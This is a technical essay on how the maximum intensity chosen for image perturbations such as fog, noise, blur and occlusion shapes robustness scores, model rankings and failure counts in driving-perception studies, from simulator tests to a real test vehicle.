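False colour, which swaps, inverts or averages the colour channels, does more harm than fog on average. At the strongest level, though, fog does more harm, with a score of 0.29 against 0.34 for false colour. At the mildest level, fog does no harm, while false colour lowers the score by 0.08. An engineer's choice of which weakness to fix first would therefore depend on the range of intensities tested. The same is true of JPEG artefacts and speckle noise, whose average scores are almost equal, although JPEG does more harm at the mild end and far less at the strong end.

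The intensity range doesn't matter for some perturbations. In 16 of the 31 rows of results, including those for brightness, contrast and all the graphic patterns, the score never fell below 0.60.

### What an average over levels conceals

About three quarters of fog's total loss comes from its worst level, where the score is 0.29. The average over all five levels is 0.56, but the other four average (5 × 0.56 − 0.29) / 4, or about 0.63, which is close to the clean score. The same calculation for false colour gives 0.54, so that perturbation does harm throughout its range.

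If the assessors had been slightly stricter and excluded the strongest fog level, fog would have dropped from the seventh most harmful perturbation to near the middle of the list. The test would also have missed a real weakness in SegFormer, which scored only 0.365 on the Virtual KITTI scenes that are rendered with fog. Only the strongest level of added fog lowered its score that far. Judging by the published average, best and worst scores, it must have scored at least about 0.45 on each of the other four levels.

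Averaging also gives every level the same weight, though thick fog is rarely as common as haze on a road. Equal weighting is a strange choice for a safety test, where the rare conditions may matter most. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that combining levels may hide effects at particular intensities, and they published their full logs so that others can look at each level separately.

Level numbers are also unreliable for comparing one perturbation with another. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using three levels of each perturbation. Averaged over nine models on a general set of questions, the mildest glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6, even though the darkened picture looks much worse to a person. Because a mean over levels can hide such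 failures, the paper also reports each model's largest loss at the mildest level, which ranged from 6.1 to 10.8 points. This measure is easy to add to any test, and it catches faults that a search for the strongest readable perturbation would miss.

### When two models change places

Models can swap ranks simply because they lose accuracy at different rates. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) treats the accuracy of model i at noise strength τ as a nearly straight line:

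$$A_i(\tau) \approx p_i - \rho_i\,\tau$$

Here p is the accuracy on clean images and ρ is the rate of loss. If model 1 starts higher but loses accuracy faster than model 2, the lines cross at

$$\tau^* = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\rho_1 - \rho_2}$$

Suppose model 1 starts three points ahead but loses 30 more points than model 2 per unit of σ. If both scores fall in a straight line, model 2 is better once σ exceeds 0.10. With five equal steps up to a maximum M, the average strength is 0.6M, so model 2 has the higher average score only once M exceeds 0.10 / 0.6, or about 0.17. For any maximum between 0.10 and 0.17, model 1 scores higher on average but lower at the strongest level. Real curves bend, as SegFormer's did in fog, so it is hard to predict where the ranking will change without testing several levels.

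The first comparisons with human limits found such swaps among image classifiers. Hu and colleagues ranked seven models on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, once at the benchmark's preset levels and once over the full, wider range that people tolerated. On the benchmark, RLAT came first with 99.10% accuracy, slightly ahead of Gauss50percent, which came third with 98.97%. Over the human-tolerated range, RLAT's accuracy was 94.43% and Gauss50percent's was 97.01%. In the ranking by accuracy lost, Gauss50percent rose to first and RLAT fell to fifth, although the paper's text, unlike its table, places RLAT last.

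Some of the other rank swaps in that paper reflect differences too small to mean much. DeepAugment and ANT_SIN traded third and fourth place under Gaussian noise on ImageNet, but their losses differed by only 0.08 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in ResNet-50's result on the same test.

Shen and colleagues found similar reversals in 2024. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in the styles of paintings, did better than the related model SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but worse over the full range of visual change. NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new were almost level on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix_new was ahead over the full range. Both differences arise because ImageNet-C has too few mildly noisy images. With uniform noise, DeiT-B beat DeiT-S up to a visual change of 0.8, then dropped well below it, so a test with a maximum of 0.8 would not have shown DeiT-B falling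 behind.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models only named what was in a photograph. Newer work tests models that plan a drive. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) compared 11 planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans from 0 to 100 on recorded scenes, with other road users moving as they did in the recording. Of the 55 pairs of planners, 17 changed order between clean images and images with added snow. The rank correlation was (38 − 17) / 55, or 0.38, where 1 would mean an identical order.

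The snow comparison uses one fixed strength, so it shows that perturbing images changes the ranking but not how much the maximum strength matters. The blur tests do show this. DriveBase+ and DriveBase-8B are two versions of the same planner, but only DriveBase+ had its vision-and-language model adapted to blurred and darkened images. At a blur radius of 2, the gap between them was a negligible 0.02 points. At a radius of 8, DriveBase+ was 1.35 points ahead. A test that ended at radius 2 would not have shown the benefit of the extra training.

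It also matters who chose the intensity range, because a developer who knows which perturbations a model trained on can make its lead look larger by raising their maximum intensity. Fu and colleagues trained their own model, DriveBase+, on images with blur of radius 4 and on images at half brightness. It led three other planners by 0.56 to 2.34 points on clean images and by 4.30 to 5.39 points under stronger blur and dimming, an improvement that may well be real.

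The relative strength of different perturbations can also affect rankings. ReCogDrive-2B scored 87.34 under blur and 90.18 under dimming, while WAM-Flow scored 88.22 and 87.98, so ReCogDrive-2B has the higher average. With stronger blur and milder dimming, WAM-Flow might have the higher average.

### Noise and fog in the Alpamayo R1 studies

Alpamayo R1 uses several camera views to plan a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and outputs a one-sentence reason for it. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested the model on 1,996 recorded clips with four strengths of Gaussian noise, two of fog, one of darkening and one of brightening.

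The noise strengths are meant to match physical causes. Noise with σ = 10 represents an ordinary camera sensor, and σ = 70 represents one amplifying a very weak signal in the dark. The four strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70 only make sense on the 0-to-255 scale, so they correspond to about 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale. The strongest is close to level 4 in ImageNet-C.

The fog settings are α = 0.3, for a visibility of about 500 metres, and α = 0.7, for about 100 metres. The paper calls α a scattering coefficient, but it can't be the density β in Koschmieder's law, because a fivefold drop in visibility requires five times the density and 0.7 is only 2.3 times 0.3. Reproducing the fog therefore requires the code as well as the two numbers.

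The paper doesn't report checking whether people could still read the images. The physical descriptions make the range easier to argue about, but a camera in near darkness may well produce pictures that a driver couldn't use.

The average error in the table below is the mean distance between the car's planned and actual positions. The last two columns compare the output on each perturbed clip with the output on its clean version.

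| Condition | Average error | Explanation changed | Deviation above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

The intensity at which errors begin depends on the measure. At σ = 10, the average error had not risen significantly, but the explanation had changed in almost a fifth of the clips. From σ = 50 to σ = 70, the added error doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the four noise levels and suggest it as a rule of thumb, though they acknowledge that four points are too few to support it well. The line would be risky to use beyond σ = 70, because the error was rising faster at high noise levels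 than at low ones.

They call noise at σ = 70 the dominant threat, but that ranking comes largely from the range of intensities tested. Heavy fog and noise at σ = 30 gave nearly the same results in all three columns, so the two would have tied if the noise tests had stopped at 30. Fog can also get much thicker than fog with 100 metres of visibility.

The last column sounds more alarming than it is. The deviation combines all 64 planned positions by squaring the 64 distances, adding them up and taking the square root. If every position moves by the same distance d, the result is

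$$\sqrt{64\,d^2} = 8d$$

A deviation of 5 metres can therefore mean that each position moved by about 0.63 metres. That doesn't support the paper's description of the deviation as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. A shift of 0.63 metres can still matter when passing a cyclist, so the column is useful as a warning that plans have changed, but not as a count of serious errors.

### Noise limits for different driving scenarios

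In a second paper on the same clips, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, worked out a noise limit for each driving scenario. The limit is the highest tested σ at which the average error stays less than 15% above the error on clean images. For all clips together it is 50. This table adds the 15% allowance in metres:

| Scenario | Clips | Clean error | Allowance | Noise limit (σ) | Largest deviations |
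|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 0.29 m | 30 | 13.6% |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 | 8.8% |

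Four scenarios have a limit of 70 only because the test had no stronger noise. Their real limits could be anywhere above that, so the table can't be used to rank those four by noise tolerance.

The overall limit is also less firm than it looks. On the clips with a scenario label, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres and the rule allowed 2.209, so whether the published limit would be 50 or 70 depended on half a centimetre. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, stop signals kept their limit of 70 in only 56% of the samples and intersections in 58%. They call the 15% allowance reasonable but arbitrary, though they found that allowances of 10% or 20% moved each scenario's limit by at most one step.

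A percentage allowance permits a larger increase in error where the model is already inaccurate. At stop signals, the perturbations raised the average error by up to 0.36 metres, the largest increase of any well-sampled scenario, but the allowance was 0.37 metres, so stop signals passed at σ = 70. In vehicle following, the error rose by up to 0.34 metres, which exceeded the allowance of 0.26 metres, so that scenario failed. With a fixed allowance of 0.30 metres, both would have failed, stop signals by the larger margin.

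The last column of the table gives another reason not to treat stop signals as safe. It shows how often the deviation fell in the two highest of six bands when a perturbation changed the model's explanation. The average deviations in those bands are 76 and 124 metres, or roughly 10 and 16 metres per planned position. That share was about four times as high for stop signals as for lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain that a traffic light stands out even in a noisy image, so the model seldom gets it wrong, but confusing "stop" with "go" changes the whole plan. In lane keeping, they say, faint markings disappear earlier, but the errors are small.

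Fog did the most harm at stop signals and while passing, whereas strong noise did the most harm when nudging around an obstacle. There it added 1.13 metres to the average error, but that scenario had only seven clips, too few to rely on. The human limit probably varies between scenarios too, since a person can see a red light through noise that hides the edge of a lane. This paper doesn't report a check with people either, so we can't tell whether the model failed before a driver would have.

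### Hazard verdicts on BDD100K

Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used 2,000 road images from the BDD100K dataset to test whether perturbations change a hazard warning. CLIP compares each image x with a set of hazard descriptions H, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and a set of harmless ones N, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score is the best match among the first minus the best match among the second:

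$$\Lambda(x) = \max_{h \in H} \mathrm{sim}(x, h) - \max_{n \in N} \mathrm{sim}(x, n)$$

A positive score counts as a hazard. Richards divided a range for each of seven perturbations into five evenly spaced levels, and recorded how often the verdict differed from the one on the clean image:

| Perturbation | Range | Verdict changed | Hazard lost | Hazard gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 3 to 25 pixels | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
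| Occlusion | 5% to 60% | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | σ from 1 to 8 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.8 to 0.2 of brightness | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | density 0.15 to 0.75 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| JPEG compression | quality 90 to 10 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | 0.9 to 0.2 of size | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The paper gives no reason for the endpoints and reports no check with people. The percentages combine all five levels, so they don't show at which level the errors begin. The score generally changed more as intensity increased, most sharply for motion blur and occlusion. The results also combine all kinds of road scene, so they can't show whether motorways and junctions differ as Alpamayo R1's scenarios did.

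Fog and JPEG compression changed the same number of verdicts, but JPEG compression almost always removed a hazard warning, while fog removed and added warnings about equally often. For a braking system, that difference matters more than the total number of changes. A lost warning isn't always an error, because Richards compared the verdicts only with CLIP's own verdicts on clean images, which may have been wrong.

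This ranking depends on the endpoints as much as SegFormer's ranking did. Downsampling looks almost harmless, but common versions of CLIP first shrink every picture to 224 pixels on a side, so reducing a BDD100K frame from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 256 by 144 removes less detail than the setting of 0.2 suggests. Motion blur might have ranked lower if its range had stopped at 15 pixels, the strength Fu and colleagues used.

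The highest occlusion levels are probably too strong for this task. The five levels cover about 5%, 19%, 33%, 46% and 60% of the image, and a person can't rule out a pedestrian behind a mask that hides nearly half the road. Most of the verdicts that changed under occlusion became hazard warnings, which Richards counts as false alarms. But a driver who can't see 60% of the scene should also slow down, so the warning may be correct at the highest levels.

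## Effects on hazards found in simulated driving

In a closed-loop simulator, a tester can count crashes and lane departures as well as wrong labels. When a program picks the tests, the intensity range also affects where the program searches for failures.

### SiMOOD's search for hazards

*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches for perturbations that cause hazards in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its uses include testing automatic emergency braking. According to the paper, error rates on a set of altered images can be misleading because many out-of-distribution images never cause a failure.

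The system tested was YOLO v6, a network that locates and names objects in an image. Slides by Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), also titled *SiMOOD*, list 15 categories of perturbation, each with its own intensity levels, including "no effect", for a total of 175 settings. Ferreira's project page, *Safe AI for autonomous vehicles*, gives a count of 30 transformations instead, so anyone repeating the test should take the list from the code.

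Trying every combination would take too long. If the 175 settings are spread evenly over the categories, two perturbations can be combined in about 12,000 ways, and three in far more. The program uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the combinations that score best, then mixes and alters them to make new ones. The program applies the selected combinations to every frame of the simulation and records any hazards. According to the paper, the genetic algorithm cuts the time needed to find a set of hazards at least tenfold.

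A single perturbation was enough to cause some hazards. The car hit a fallen tree that the detector had missed, and it hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke. Condensation on the lens made the detector report an object that wasn't there.

The slides include no check of whether people could still read the images, and no comparison with a wider or narrower intensity range. This matters most for the smoke, because the remedy for the crash depends on whether a person could have seen the pedestrian. If the pedestrian was still visible, the detector was at fault, but if nobody could have seen the pedestrian, the car should have slowed down.

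Ferreira and colleagues also found hazards that appeared only when two perturbations were combined. The detector found a pedestrian under either perturbation alone but missed the pedestrian when both were applied, even at a lower intensity. A test that applies one perturbation at a time can't find such a hazard, however high its maximum intensity.

Combinations of perturbations also need their own limit based on what people can read. Suppose fog leaves a pedestrian with 30% of their original contrast, and a misted lens leaves 30% of the remaining contrast. The image may be readable with either perturbation alone, but both together leave only 9% of the contrast. A tester who sets the maximum for each perturbation separately therefore can't assume that combining two at level 5 gives a valid test image.

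The order of the perturbations also makes a large difference to the image for some pairs, although the slides describe the differences as subtle. If a program adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38 and then applies ImageNet-C's strongest defocus blur, the blur averages about 350 pixels to produce each new one, which reduces the noise to about σ = 0.02, ignoring clipping. If the program blurs first, all the noise remains. Blur should normally come first, because in a real camera the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise.

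SiMOOD's results come from one type of detector and variations on one fixed scenario. They show that certain hazards exist, but the number of hazards found is weak evidence of how common they would be on the road.

### Fifty drives per perturbation

Lambertenghi and colleagues made a more systematic count in their 2025 simulator study. They tested DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. They trained it on a human driver's data in two open-source simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, then ran it on ten roads ranging from straight to very curvy. It completed all ten in both simulators with clean images.

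Each perturbation had 50 drives in each simulator, covering ten roads at five intensity levels. A drive failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds. To keep up with the simulator, a perturbation could take no more than 33.3 milliseconds per frame. Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds, so Lambertenghi and colleagues left it out.

| Perturbation | Udacity: success | Left lane | Timed out | Donkey Car: success | Left lane | Timed out |
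|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False colour | 24% | 38 | 0 | 82% | 5 | 4 |
| Snow | 30% | 35 | 0 | 96% | 2 | 0 |
| Fog | 54% | 23 | 0 | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| JPEG artefacts | 66% | 1 | 16 | 98% | 1 | 0 |
| Greyscale | 66% | 13 | 4 | 88% | 6 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 2 | 5 | 98% | 0 | 1 |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 | 1 | 52% | 17 | 7 |

Fog caused 23 failures in Udacity and 5 in Donkey Car across the same five numbered intensity levels. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference in car physics is the likely reason. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly according to the commands. That may explain why Udacity had more failures overall, but contrast changes did much more harm in Donkey Car. The simulators also had different images and separately trained models, so physics is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

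DAVE-2 failed 17 of 50 drives in the Udacity simulator with greyscale applied. Road scenes stay readable in greyscale at full strength, so these failures can't be dismissed on the grounds that the maximum was too high.

The results also differ from those for SegFormer, the pixel-labelling model in the same study. Snow only lowered SegFormer's average IoU from 0.66 to 0.64, but it caused 35 failed drives in Udacity. Poisson (shot) noise lowered SegFormer's IoU to 0.50, but DAVE-2 still completed all 50 drives in Udacity. The closed loop can't be the only reason for these differences, since the models perform different tasks. Even so, a labelling model's scores are a poor basis for deciding which perturbations to leave out of a driving test.

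Perturbations can make driving worse even when the car completes the drive. DAVE-2 had a 100% success rate on the Udacity roads both with clean images and with Poisson noise, but the noise cut its average time from 97 seconds to 50, so it was driving about twice as fast. Gaussian noise raised steering jitter on completed Udacity drives from 2.8% to 44.8%. Recording speed and jitter at each intensity level would help testers find where driving starts to get worse.

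Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained DAVE-2 further on drives perturbed at all five levels and tested it on new roads, with weather that the Udacity simulator renders as part of the scene. Success rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow, which suggests that training on the perturbed images helped. However, extra training alone may explain some of the gains, because success in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, and the study had no comparison model with the same amount of extra training on clean images. The study also doesn't show whether the mild levels or the strong ones helped.

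### Where in the range the failures lie

The overall success rates don't show at which levels the car failed. The study's table does have a "Std" column beside the success rates, but its values reach 258. Five percentages between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above about 55, so the label must be wrong.

The values do match one tenth of the variance of the five success rates. With that reading, all 66 entries correspond to whole numbers of completed roads, which would be a remarkable coincidence if it were wrong. For the rows below, only one set of five counts fits both the success rate and the variance:

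| Perturbation and simulator | Roads completed out of ten, from best level to worst | Success, all levels | Success without the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, Udacity | 10, 10, 6, 1, 0 | 54% | 68% |
| Fog, Donkey Car | 10, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 90% | 93% |
| False colour, Udacity | 9, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 24% | 30% |
| False colour, Donkey Car | 10, 10, 10, 8, 3 | 82% | 95% |
| Greyscale, Udacity | 10, 9, 9, 5, 0 | 66% | 83% |
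| Gaussian noise, Udacity | 9, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 86% | 88% |

The counts don't show which level was the worst. It was probably level 5 for fog and false colour, and the published logs would show whether it was.

The maximum intensity level affects the results far more for some perturbations than for others. Under Gaussian noise, the failures in Udacity were spread almost evenly across levels, so removing a level would change the success rate by at most two points. Under fog, 19 of the 23 failures occurred at the two worst levels. All nine false colour failures in Donkey Car also occurred at the two worst levels, so capping intensity at the third level would have made false colour appear harmless there. With the same cap in Udacity, it would still have caused 18 failures in 30 drives.

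### One failure count under two maxima

PerturbationDrive spaces its intensity levels evenly up to the maximum, so lowering the maximum makes every level milder. The fog results from Udacity can give a rough idea of how this affects the number of hazards found.

Suppose that success fell steadily as the fog got thicker, that the levels were evenly spaced from zero, and that the number of failures rose in a straight line between one level and the next. Strength is given as a percentage of the published maximum:

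| Level | Published maximum: strength | Failures out of ten | Maximum 20% lower: strength | Estimated failures out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 32% | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 4 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 9 | 64% | 5 |
| 5 | 100% | 10 | 80% | 9 |
| Total | | 23 of 50 | | about 16 of 50 |

The success rate rises from 54% to about 69%, although the model, the roads and the simulator are the same. If the maximum were 20% higher instead, and the model still failed on all ten roads in the thicker fog, there would be about 28 failures and the success rate would fall to about 43%.

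In the invented example with three assessors, the strictest stopped about 20% below the most lenient, which is not an extreme difference. Readers should therefore ignore a 15-point difference between two systems if each was tested with its own maximum.

The strength at which the car starts to fail is more stable. On either scale, DAVE-2 begins to fail between 40% and 60% of the published maximum. If testers report that strength as a raw parameter value, along with the failure count, readers can compare results across ranges.

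### Tests that stop at the first failure

Running every level on every road takes a lot of simulator time. Leonhard and colleagues describe a "greedy" strategy for closed-loop tests that takes less. The program starts at a low intensity and raises it until the system fails or the levels run out. After a failure, it moves on to the next perturbation. Recorded images involve no drive that could fail, so the program runs all levels on them.

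Suppose a tester applies this strategy to each road separately, and a road that fails at one fog level also fails at every thicker level. With the Udacity counts, four roads would first fail at level 3, five at level 4 and one at level 5. The test would need 37 drives instead of 50.

The greedy test counts a road as failed if it fails anywhere in the intensity range, so its result depends even more on the maximum level than an average does. All ten roads failed this test, although 54% of the full set of drives succeeded. With a maximum at level 4, nine roads would have failed, and with a maximum at level 3, only four would have.

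If the tester adds a stronger level to a greedy test and keeps the old ones, the number of failed roads can't fall. Tests on the roads that had already failed stop at the same point as before, and the car is tested once more on the others. Extending the test can therefore make it look more severe. The effect of stretching the range and dividing it again is less predictable, because all the levels change and the new ones may skip a strength at which the car used to fail.

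Extra levels can also add failures that have little to do with intensity. Gaussian noise caused seven failures in Udacity, with one or two at every level. If they occurred on seven different roads, a greedy test would count 70% of roads as failed, although 86% of the drives succeeded. A tester can check for this by repeating the first failed drive several times and testing the same road one level higher. If the car usually passes those drives, the failure doesn't mark a reliable threshold.

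### Searches that choose the intensity

PerturbationDrive can also search for failures with an evolutionary algorithm, the same general approach as SiMOOD's. Each test has four variables:

- the number of turns in the road
- the average curvature
- the type of perturbation
- the intensity level

The program simulates each test for 30 seconds and scores it on four objectives. Three reward a large average distance from the lane centre, a large maximum distance and a long time before failure. The fourth indicates how critical the outcome was, based on events such as timeouts. The algorithm, NSGAII-DT, is a version of a standard method that keeps a test unless another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

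By default, the search keeps 75 tests at a time and runs for 50 generations. Leonhard and colleagues report a total of up to 7,500 evaluations, although 75 × 50 is 3,750. At 30 seconds each, even 3,750 evaluations take about 31 hours of simulated driving.

High-intensity tests can dominate such a search. If stronger perturbations push the car further from the lane centre, tests at level 5 will score well on two of the four objectives, and variations of them will fill later generations. The time objective favours weaker perturbations, because a car in thick fog may leave the road at once. Leonhard and colleagues don't report how the tests or failures were distributed across the levels, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

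Setting the maximum intensity too high could therefore do more harm in a search than in a full grid of tests. Suppose level 5 is beyond the human limit. A grid of 3,750 drives would use 750 of them, or a fifth, on unreadable images. A search of the same size that ran four fifths of its drives at level 5 would use 3,000, and most of the hazards it found might be invalid.

The simplest precaution is to run a separate search at each level, with the same number of drives. The tester can then compare the levels fairly, although each search gets fewer drives unless the total number increases. Another option is to add low intensity as a fifth objective and search for the mildest perturbation that still makes the car fail. In that case, the tester should measure intensity as a share of each perturbation's human limit, not by level number.

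### Why the ranking holds only for its levels

An evolutionary search needs to make small changes to a test. It can easily make a bend slightly sharper, but there is no obvious small step from fog to false colour. Leonhard and colleagues therefore ranked the perturbations by their effect on DAVE-2's driving, so that the search can replace one perturbation with another of similar effect by moving a place or two along the ranking.

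The ranking comes from 2,450 scenarios, which tested 49 perturbations at five levels on ten roads. Each road had eight 25-metre segments, with angles of up to 35 degrees between them. Leonhard and colleagues first checked that the car could complete all ten roads without perturbations.

Each perturbation's rank depends on its results at all five levels, so changing a maximum intensity can change the ranking. In the 2025 Donkey Car results, for example, false colour was more harmful than fog over all five levels, with a success rate of 82% against 90%. Without the worst level of each, false colour was slightly less harmful, at 95% against 93%. Without the two worst levels, false colour had no failures in 30 drives, while fog had two.

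The order also depends on the simulator. In the 2025 study, contrast changes were among the least harmful perturbations in Udacity and among the most harmful in Donkey Car. Leonhard and colleagues used both simulators for the ranking but don't explain how they combined the results. A single list can hide a large difference between the two simulators, and another driving model might produce a different order.

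A wrong ranking makes the search less efficient, because neighbouring perturbations no longer have similar effects, and the search may never try some harmful ones. The failures it finds are still valid, since the program still simulates every test.

Anyone who changes the levels should therefore update the ranking before running the search. Repeating all 2,450 drives would take about 66 hours in one simulator at 97 seconds per drive, the average for clean images in Udacity. If only the maximum for fog has changed, the tester can repeat the 50 fog drives in about 80 minutes and move fog to its new place in the ranking.

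## Effects on failures of a real test vehicle

On a real street, the bends, the parked cars and the car's mechanics are all genuine, and a perturbation alters only the sensor data. In July 2026, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco published a study of 72 perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat, which drove along a public street at a fixed 20 km/h. For 41 of the perturbations they altered camera images. For the other 31 they altered the output of the car's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances and delivers them as a cloud of points. (The paper's text counts 42 camera perturbations, but its table lists 41, and only 41 fits the total of 72.)

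The car ran two driving systems. DAVE-2, the network from the simulator tests, steered from camera images. The LiDAR system first found objects in the point cloud, then planned a path around them using a stored map, and finally steered along that path.

### From level 5 downwards

As in the simulator, a camera perturbation had to take no more than about 33 milliseconds per image. Five were too slow, which left 36 for the tests on the real vehicle.

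Lambertenghi and colleagues started each perturbation at level 5 and moved down a level only after a failure. Based on the outcomes in their table, this took 72 camera drives. Starting at level 1 and stopping at the first failure would have taken 159, because 21 of the 36 perturbations never made the car fail and would each have needed all five drives.

The same outcomes show how many perturbations would have caused a failure if the test had started at a lower level. The last four columns give the kind of failure at that level:

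| Maximum | Perturbations causing a failure | Erratic start | Oversteer | Understeer | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 15 of 36 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 4 | 10 of 36 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 9 of 36 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 2 | 2 of 36 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 0 of 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an erratic start, the steering swings so hard from one image to the next that the drive can't begin. Oversteer means the car steers too sharply and leaves its path, and understeer means it steers too little in a bend and drifts outwards.

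A few people set the levels through the visual inspection described earlier, so the position of level 5 depends on their judgement. If the levels are evenly spaced from zero, lowering the maximum by 20% would put it at the current level 4, and a third of the harmful perturbations would no longer be identified as harmful. Respacing the levels below the new maximum wouldn't change this, because the car would already have passed at that maximum.

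Lowering the maximum from level 4 to level 3 removes only one perturbation from the count, while lowering it from level 3 to level 2 removes seven. A tester who can't decide whether the human limit is nearer to level 3 or level 4 would therefore report almost the same result either way.

### The levels nobody drove

The rows below level 5 are based on the assumption that a car that succeeds at one level would also succeed at every milder one. No drive confirmed this for the 21 perturbations that passed at level 5. If the assumption were wrong for all of them, the count for a maximum at level 4 would be 31 instead of 10.

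The assumption that a car that passes at level 5 would also pass at lower levels is probably right for most perturbations. On recorded images, DAVE-2's steering error rose clearly with the level for 32 of the camera perturbations. But for C-E-IV it fell as the level rose, and for C-E-III and C-C-IX it peaked at a middle level. The car passed at level 5 with all three, so it was never driven with them at the levels where the error on recorded images was highest, which would have taken only three more drives.

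A single success is also weak evidence. In another part of the study, DAVE-2 drove a longer route three times on wet ground, without any artificial perturbation. It left the road once, collided once and completed the route once. If a perturbation at level 5 had the same effect, a single drive would clear it about one time in three. More generally, after n successes in n independent drives, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

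$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 95% after one drive, 63% after three and 26% after ten. Repeat drives are most useful at the top level, because a success there ends the testing of that perturbation. Two more drives for each of the 21 perturbations that passed would have raised the total from 72 to 114, still well below 159.

### Different failures at different levels

The maximum level also affects which kind of failure a tester sees. Cutout, which blanks out patches of the image, caused an erratic start at levels 5 and 4. At level 3 the car got under way and then understeered, and at level 2 it completed the route. A tester who used only level 5 would find a car that can't set off, which is a nuisance but fairly easy to detect before anyone is in danger. The level 3 failure is more worrying because the car is already moving. Testers can find both failures by continuing to lower levels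 after the first one.

The kind of failure does not measure harm either. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped where the failures happened and found a cluster of collisions next to a cluster of understeer. They explain the collisions as milder understeer, in which the car began to recover after the turn but still drifted into the parked cars. A slightly weaker perturbation could therefore change the recorded failure from "understeer" to "collision".

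The car could pass at level 5 and still drive poorly. Under the perturbation C-F-III, it completed the route at level 5, but its steering jitter was 13.1, the highest in the table and nearly five times the lowest. Because that drive counted as a success, nobody tested lower levels to find where the steering became so unsteady. A tester who starts at the top level could also limit jitter and move down a level whenever the car exceeds that limit.

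### Steering errors on recordings and failures on the street

Before the road tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues applied each camera perturbation to a 128-second recording of 3,840 images. For each image i, they compared DAVE-2's steering angle on the altered version, θ̃, with its angle on the original, θ, and averaged the squared differences:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)^2$$

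The angles appear to be steering-wheel angles in radians, judging by the paper's comparisons with steering-wheel turns. The square root of the mean squared error (MSE) therefore gives a typical error in the steering-wheel angle.

Average MSE works better as a rough screen than the paper's conclusions suggest. Among the perturbations tested on the car, the six with the largest average MSE all made it fail at level 5. If we pair each perturbation that made the car fail at level 5 with each one that did not, the one that caused the failure has the larger average MSE in about 85% of the pairs.

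Offline error is a poor guide to the level at which failures begin. High-pass filtering, which keeps edges and fine texture but removes broad areas of light and shade, had an average MSE of 0.10, or about 18 degrees at the steering wheel. The error was nearly the same at all five levels, but on the street the car completed the route at level 4 and collided at level 5, after 96% of the route. With one drive at each level, the difference could also be luck. Raindrops caused a larger offline error, yet the car completed the route with them at level 5.

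Other perturbations show the same mismatch between MSE and failures. For C-B-II, the MSE never rose above 0.50, but the car failed at levels 3, 4 and 5. C-C-VIII had an average MSE of 0.80, but the car passed at level 5.

One reason is that squaring an error removes its direction. Suppose that 15 degrees at the steering wheel turn the front wheels by one degree, and that the axles are 2.8 metres apart. A constant error of 18 degrees to the left moves the car sideways by about 0.4 metres over the first 10 metres of road and 1.5 metres over 20. An 18-degree error that switches between left and right with every image gives the same MSE, but the car stays close to its course.

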